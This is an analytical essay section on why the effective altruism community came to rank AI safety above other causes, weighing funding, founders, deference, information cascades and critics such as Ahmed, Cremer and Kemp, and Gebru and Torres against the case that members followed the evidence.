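80,000 Hours has influenced where people work as well as where they give. It has ranked AI first since 2016, though its main article on AI long dealt mostly with systems whose goals conflict with human interests, according to its *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025). Its current guide ranks three problems almost equally at the top: loss of control over advanced AI, the use of AI to concentrate power, and engineered pandemics. Great-power conflict, factory farming, global health and climate change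 rank lower.

In April 2025, 80,000 Hours went further and made AI the focus of nearly all its new work. *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) gives the reasons: AGI could plausibly arrive within a decade, laws and norms about it can still be influenced, and the organisation had too few researchers to cover AI well alongside everything else. 80,000 Hours kept its old articles online but said it would do little or no research on careers in other fields.

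The job board changed more slowly. 80,000 Hours' *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) announced in July that the board would no longer list mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. It still lists junior jobs in those fields, mainly so that people can build skills they might later use on AI. It also keeps biosecurity and nuclear security jobs at every level, because AI may help people make weapons or upset the balance between nuclear powers. Since the 2025 change, about 88% of users had already been clicking only or mostly on jobs relevant to advanced AI, and 8% only or mostly on other jobs.

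Although AI safety is a top priority, few people work on it. 80,000 Hours estimates that under 10,000 people work on all AI risks, including about 1,000 who research alignment and control and only tens who work directly on preventing people from using AI to concentrate power. These figures help explain why the Summit respondents wanted more work on human takeover, even though many of them presumably think misaligned AI is at least as dangerous.

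### The case for spreading the effort

Critics within the movement accept that AI matters but think the community relies too heavily on one view of it. One reader of the April 2025 announcement warned that 80,000 Hours could lose credibility for years if AI levels off at impressive but not transformative abilities, and suggested a separate organisation for AI careers. 80,000 Hours concedes that its withdrawal from other fields makes them more neglected. It also accepts that work outside AI is often more tractable, and that Marcus Davis, who has argued for more humility about ranking causes, might be right.

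Another critic objected that 80,000 Hours, which was founded to compare causes, was now in effect treating the comparison as finished. Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours replied that anyone trying to do good has to aim at some intermediate goal. That is true, but an organisation that stops researching other causes will find it harder to notice if it has chosen the wrong goal. 80,000 Hours admits that its views on problems unrelated to AI will probably go out of date.

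Its main answer to the call for balance is that the world as a whole should have a balanced portfolio, and that one person or small organisation should fill the largest gap in it. Governments and other charities will keep working on climate change whatever effective altruists do. Someone with one career can't spread it evenly over ten problems, and a small team learns more by concentrating. Staff responded to the concern about credibility by saying that a broader approach would also have drawbacks, because the organisation would misrepresent its own views and fail to reach people who want advice on AI.

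This answer is convincing for climate change but weaker for nuclear war. By the community's own test, the next dollar for nuclear work became more valuable when the MacArthur Foundation left the field.

The ranking also depends on values. 80,000 Hours says that if it rejected its views on the arrival of AGI, existential risk, future generations and uncertain projects, AI would stand out less, and factory farming and global health would move up. But someone who expects transformative AGI by 2030 and cares only about people alive today could still plausibly put AI and pandemics first.

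A newer argument for balance is that AI safety now raises much more money. If tractability stays constant, raising spending from $550 million to $1.8 billion cuts the good done by the next dollar to about 30% of what it was. Coefficient Giving replies that the work has become more urgent, because transformative AI may arrive sooner, and more tractable, because researchers can now run useful experiments on capable models. Those changes might offset the growth in funding, but only if they make each dollar more than three times as valuable. The funder also says that a shortage of its own staff is the main thing preventing it from doing more, so hiring another good person may now matter more than adding a million dollars.

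## Sociological explanations of why AI safety came first

Members of the existential-risk community usually say they put AI safety first because the arguments for it are good. Sociologists and other critics have looked for explanations that do not depend on whether those arguments are good, such as who founded the field, who funds it and whom its members trust.

### The Princeton study

Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the politics of technology, began the best-known study of the field in 2022 with four colleagues at Princeton. She says in the Overthink podcast interview *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* that they started with the people and projects funded by the FTX Future Fund, a grant-maker backed by Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire. The team also interviewed people working on alignment about what they did each day and how they would know if their work was succeeding.

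Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* that effective altruists, students of existential risk and longtermists (who give great weight to the distant future) have merged into one "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. They examine four activities that hold it together: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

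In Ahmed's account, recruits mostly come from computer science, engineering, statistics and mathematics, with some from philosophy and physics. They read the same few books, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Ord's *The Precipice*. The 80,000 Hours job board points them to employers, and fellowships and boot camps introduce them to people already in the field. Members post research on forums without peer review and quickly build on each other's work. The community's own polls and forecasts give journalists and policymakers numbers to quote. Foundations and technology billionaires fund much of this activity, though volunteers also do much of the work.

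Most new fields have a reading list, mentors and a few main funders. Ahmed found most of her interviewees earnest, and not all considered themselves effective altruists. She started from one effective altruist's grants, which probably made the field look more unified than it was.

The study also had no comparison group. Effective altruists who work on biosecurity use the same forums and job board and have the same largest funder, yet biosecurity did not become the top priority. The practices that Ahmed and colleagues describe may explain how a priority spreads and survives, but they don't explain why that priority was AI safety.

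Later writers have worried most about quality control. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites the study's finding that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation. It proposes that researchers publish their materials so that outsiders can check them. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by building their own institutions, these researchers escaped academia's problems but may have lost some of its strengths.

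### Founders who already worried about AI

The founders' interests may explain why AI safety came first. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were writing about superintelligence long before most AI researchers took it seriously, and later members learned the subject from them. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) found that two of Bostrom's early papers had 1,046 citations between them, while one of the few papers to propose a different framework had 24. They call the comparison imperfect. The paper with 24 citations came out in 2018, so it had much less time to collect them.

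But the founders worried at least as much about nanotechnology as about AI, judging by Bostrom's 2002 list and the 2008 Oxford conference, and nanotechnology has since almost vanished from the community's priorities. The most obvious difference is that AI advanced rapidly and molecular nanotechnology did not. The founders may have decided which hazards got early attention, but they evidently could not keep one a top priority without later events that supported their concern.

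### A few large funders

According to Cremer and Kemp, Open Philanthropy had given $196 million for potential risks from AI by December 2021, $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and $37 million for other global catastrophic risks. AI's share was 59%, although some of that money went to work unrelated to existential risk. The 2024 book version, *Democratising Risk*, adds that wealthy donors often also hold advisory positions.

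A funder can affect which risks a community prioritizes without telling anyone what to think. If it pays for twice as many jobs in AI safety as in biosecurity, more AI specialists will write forum posts, advise students and attend meetings. A later survey of the community will show more concern about AI, even if nobody has changed their mind.

Alternatively, donors and researchers may have heard the same arguments and both found them convincing. To test these explanations against each other, we would need funding to change for reasons unrelated to the danger. FTX's bankruptcy in November 2022 ended the Future Fund, and concern about AI kept growing. But OpenAI released ChatGPT the same month, which could have raised concern despite the lost funding, so this is not good evidence against the funding explanation.

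Nuclear war fits the funding explanation better. If effective altruists had followed their own test of danger and neglectedness, they should have rated nuclear security higher after the field lost its main donor and the danger, in Ord's view, had grown. They rated it lower, though they may have done so because they were more impressed by the progress in AI.

### Recruitment and separate networks

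Skeptics can correct a field's mistakes only if they have contact with its members. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) maps co-authorship across 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. It reports that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one of the two fields. If authors chose partners without regard to field, the share would be roughly half.

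The two fields are separate, but less so than that figure suggests. About a quarter of safety researchers' collaborations, and a third of ethics researchers', are with people outside their own field. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had used vocabulary from both fields. Roytburg and Miller also stress that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the fields. But when they shuffled the field labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of that concentration comes from a few people writing many papers.

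The study's safety category includes technical work on robustness, and many researchers in that category probably have no connection with the existential-risk community. The study therefore describes a divide within AI research and gives only indirect evidence about the community.

Hiring can have a more direct effect. After three people left a forecasting organisation for a startup, *casebash's Shortform* urged such organisations to be more careful about whom they hire. The post accepts that diverse viewpoints help counter bias, but says this works only if less worried recruits don't use what they learn to speed up AI. An employer might have good reasons to follow this advice, but if many did, the field would lose sceptics and its forecasts would look more unanimous without any new evidence.

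### Deference and repeated numbers

In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (October 2022), Clarke suspected that few people who gave dates for advanced AI had worked them out themselves. Everyone might be treating everyone else's view as independent when all the views came from the same ten or so people.

A small survey that month partly supported this. *Deference on AI timelines* reports that 91 forum users most often said they relied on their own judgement and that of Ajeya Cotra, an Open Philanthropy researcher. They next most often named Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky. The survey team grouped Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky together because their views rested on similar assumptions.

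Respondents were volunteers, and some may have named themselves because independent thinking is admired on those forums. One reader of the results admitted that hearing two well-known people's predicted dates for AI's arrival had heavily influenced even opinions that felt independent. The survey asked when AI would arrive, not how dangerous it would be, so respondents might defer more or less about extinction. But some experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* counted insularity and a lack of independent thought among the community's mistakes.

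Repeated citation can also make a few guesses look like a body of evidence. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a sceptical paper, cites Ord's book and the 2008 conference survey by Sandberg and Bostrom for the longtermist view that AI is the leading existential risk. All three men worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, so the two works are less independent than they look.

The 2023 extinction statement spread in a similar way. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) describes how a speech to the European Parliament echoed its warning. Someone who heard the warning from scientists, a newspaper and a politician might think that each had assessed the danger separately.

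### How an information cascade works

Economists call one form of this an information cascade, in which people see what others have chosen, sensibly follow them, and so stop adding information of their own.

Suppose that either AI or engineered pandemics is the greater risk, and that people initially consider the two answers equally likely. Each person studies the question alone and gets evidence that points to the right answer two times in three. People then take turns announcing their choice, hearing the earlier choices but not the reasons for them. If the earlier choices and a person's own evidence balance out, that person follows their own evidence.

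| Person | Own evidence favours | Evidence this person can count | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | AI | 1 for AI | AI |
| Ben | AI | 2 for AI | AI |
| Carla | Pandemics | 2 for AI, 1 for pandemics | AI |
| David | Pandemics | 2 for AI, 1 for pandemics | AI |
| Elif | Pandemics | 2 for AI, 1 for pandemics | AI |

Carla is right to trust two pieces of evidence over one. David realises that she would have chosen AI whichever option her own evidence favoured, so he learns nothing from her choice. He is therefore in the same position as she was, and so are Elif and everyone after her. All five choose AI, although three of the five pieces of evidence favour pandemics.

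The chance of such a group settling on the wrong answer is easy to work out. The first two people are both wrong with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, and both right with probability 4/9. If they disagree, their evidence cancels out and the next two people start afresh. The group therefore ends up wrong with probability

(1/9) / (1/9 + 4/9) = 1/5

Adding more people doesn't help. By contrast, if 100 people voted without hearing each other, the majority would be wrong less than one time in a thousand.

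Cascades are less likely when people give exact probabilities. After hearing Ana and Ben, Carla would put the chance that AI is the greater risk at 67% if her own evidence favoured pandemics and at 89% if it favoured AI. David could tell from her number which risk her evidence favoured. Explaining her reasons would help even more.

So a cascade is more plausible for visible choices, such as which career to take or which cause to put first, than for estimates of extinction risk. The community does agree more about the ranking than about its risk estimates, which varied enormously among leaders at the 2026 Summit. But the same pattern would appear if the case for ranking AI first were strong and the risk were very hard to estimate. Nobody has tested for a cascade directly, for instance by asking some newcomers for a ranking before they learn what others think.

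### Narrow values and discouraged dissent

Cremer and Kemp, who worked at the Oxford and Cambridge institutes for existential risk when they wrote their paper, object to what they call the field's "techno-utopian approach". They say that it combines three uncommon beliefs:

- Transhumanism holds that it would be valuable for people to become, or be succeeded by, beings with longer and richer lives.
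- Total utilitarianism aims for the largest possible sum of well-being, so creating more happy people counts as a gain.
- Strong longtermism holds that, at least in some situations, we should choose whatever is best for the very long-run future.

On this view, a peaceful and fair society that lasts a billion years without much new technology would count as an existential catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp think few people would accept that. They cite a survey in which only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. They argue that a field whose advice affects everyone should not depend on one rare set of values and should study how people might go extinct separately from why extinction would be bad.

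One reader replied that ignoring the long term is undemocratic too, because it puts the interests of people alive now far ahead of everyone else's.

The three beliefs explain why someone would put extinction above poverty, but not why they would put AI above engineered pandemics, which could destroy the same future. The beliefs may favour AI if catastrophe is defined to include more than extinction, but this can't be the whole explanation, since the superforecasters considered only deaths and still ranked AI first.

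Cremer and Kemp's account of publishing their paper is more troubling than their list of beliefs. The paper went through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, and they say they lost friends and collaborators. Some senior scholars tried to stop publication, largely because they feared offending funders. Cremer and Kemp did not know whether that fear was justified. When the paper came out, one person offered to fund more criticism of this kind, and another who recommends grants said that well-argued attacks on orthodoxy would count in an applicant's favour. This is some evidence that the scholars misjudged the funders. But people who expect punishment keep quiet even if they are wrong to expect it, and other members of the community privately thanked Cremer and Kemp for saying what they would not say themselves.

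### A family of ideologies

In a 2024 paper presented in DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres ask why so many companies want to build artificial general intelligence. They trace the goal to a family of ideologies that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, and that they say grew out of the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They argue that these ideologies share a hope of creating superior beings and a technological utopia, and that talk of "safety" helps their followers avoid responsibility for the harm their systems do now.

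They also argue on engineering grounds that nobody can specify adequate safety tests for a machine that is supposed to do everything, whereas engineers can test a system built for a defined task against that task's demands. This argument could be right even if the history is wrong, and many AI safety researchers would probably accept a version of it.

Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative. One reason to doubt it is that the label seems to cover people who want opposite things. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares MIRI, which presents AI mainly as a threat to human survival, with the investor Marc Andreessen, who sees technological growth as the only way forward and fears stagnation and regulation. If both visions come from the same tradition, it can't explain why one group puts safety first. Gebru and Torres may explain the race to build advanced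 AI better than they explain the community's wish to restrain it.

### Whether extinction takes attention from present harms

AI ethics researchers study harms that are already happening, such as biased hiring software and wrongful arrests after mistaken face recognition. Many of them argue that talk of extinction takes money, talent and attention away from this work. Roytburg and Miller call the result "deferred justice", in which fairness has to wait until someone has dealt with speculative dangers.

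Ahmed thinks this has happened in government. Policymakers have limited time, and she says concern about AI-designed bioweapons took energy away from more ordinary regulation. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she adds that philanthropists pay for journalism fellows in major newsrooms and that about a fifth of the people on *TIME*'s recent lists of the most influential people in AI come from AI safety.

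Critics say that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, and that this distracts from present harms. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) question each step of this argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They offer a simpler explanation, which is that ChatGPT could have increased investment, and the faster development that followed could have increased concern about extinction. Even if the talk did attract investment, they argue, that would not necessarily stop anyone from dealing with present harms. They accept that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could cause a distraction.

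The best evidence about individuals is an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises it: participants who read about existential risk became more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about current harms. This counts against a simple trade-off in people's minds. It is little evidence about institutions, because a person can take on a second worry without dropping the first, but a parliamentary committee that spends an afternoon on extinction can't spend that time on current harms.

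Ethics research does not appear to have collapsed, judging by the number of papers. Roytburg and Miller counted 2,874 papers purely on safety and 2,959 purely on ethics. But two of their twelve venues were ethics conferences, which supplied nearly 1,500 papers before filtering, so the near tie depends partly on their choice of venues. The European Union, whose leaders repeated the extinction warning, also passed a law in 2024 that regulates hiring software and face recognition.

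Ahmed says work towards AGI receives far more funding than work on everyday harms. But if AI safety had not received its funding, the money would more likely have gone to Coefficient Giving's other causes, such as malaria prevention, than to AI ethics. The clearest loss of attention is also within effective altruism, where 80,000 Hours now does little new work on causes other than AI safety.

### The case that members followed the evidence

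The community's leaders prioritized AI too early for progress in the technology to fully explain their choice. 80,000 Hours ranked AI first in 2016, six years before ChatGPT, when the best evidence of rapid progress was in image recognition and games. The leaders must have relied mainly on arguments about future systems, or on each other's views.

Ordinary effective altruists changed their priorities later than the movement's leaders. They still put global poverty first in 2019, but by 2022 they ranked AI equally with it. *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes a recent retreat where nearly all of the rest of the programme was about technical AI safety and AI policy, which surprised someone whose experience was mostly from before 2023. We would expect this delay whether members were waiting for better evidence or leaders' views took several years to spread, so timing alone can't show which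 explanation is right.

Concern among people outside the community is stronger support. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 of a "catastrophe" in which machines come to dominate people, four decades before the community existed. The AI researchers who had thought little about the subject still gave a median of 5% in 2023, and most of the superforecasters had never attended an effective altruism meetup. Neither group was free of the community's influence, since community members ran the surveys and wrote much of the background reading. But it is hard to see how recruitment, grants or loyalty could have produced their answers.

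Outsiders are less inclined to rank AI safety above every other cause. Few of the AI researchers in the UCL survey named existential risk as their greatest worry, and superforecasters put nuclear war first when they divided an imaginary budget from scratch.

People have changed their minds in both directions. Ahmed noticed that sceptics on the edge of the community suddenly became very concerned after ChatGPT. In a discussion of *The AI people have been right a lot*, one long-standing sceptic admitted not wanting their ego hurt by having been wrong, but still thought it had been fair to doubt that AI safety work would achieve much. The three who left their forecasting organisation might have become less worried, been less worried all along, or wanted to run a company. Nobody has published a systematic study of people who leave.

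How people respond when their predictions fail could provide a better test of the social explanations. Ahmed wonders what people who expect utopia or disaster within three to five years will say when the time is up. If they lower their estimates when AI progresses slowly or proves easy to control, evidence is guiding them, but if they only move the date, the social explanations will look much stronger.

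### What the origin of a belief can show

A belief can have a social explanation and still be true. Most people, for example, believe that the Earth goes round the Sun because a teacher told them so. Cremer and Kemp concede the same about values, writing that whether a view is representative "says nothing about whether its philosophical pillars are wrong or right".

The origin of a belief does affect how much we can learn from the fact that people hold it. Suppose you start with a 50% probability that AI is the greatest extinction risk, and think the community would rank it first with probability 90% if it is. If the community would make the same mistake only 10% of the time when AI is not the greatest risk, learning its ranking should raise your probability to

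0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 90%

If the community's founders, funders and friendships would have produced that ranking 60% of the time anyway, your probability should rise only to 60%. If they would have produced it 90% of the time, your probability should stay at 50%, because the ranking would then not be evidence either way. Sociologists can help estimate how often these influences would have produced the ranking, but you would need evidence against the ranking itself to go below 50%.

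The critics' views can be explained sociologically too. The papers by Ahmed's team and by Gebru and Torres appeared in the same special issue of the journal *First Monday*. Its editors, Burrell and Metcalf (2024), argue in *Introduction for the special issue* that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what researchers can say in mainstream computer science. AI ethics has its own conferences, favourite books and funding sources, and the salaries of company employees who dismiss the danger depend on building AI. A reader who discounts one group's opinion for such reasons should discount the others' as well.

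*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* challenges the priority given to AI safety more directly, by disputing the arguments that capable AI systems would tend to seek power. It notes that if those arguments fail, poverty, global health and climate change become relatively more attractive causes, however sincerely or independently people came to believe in the danger from AI.
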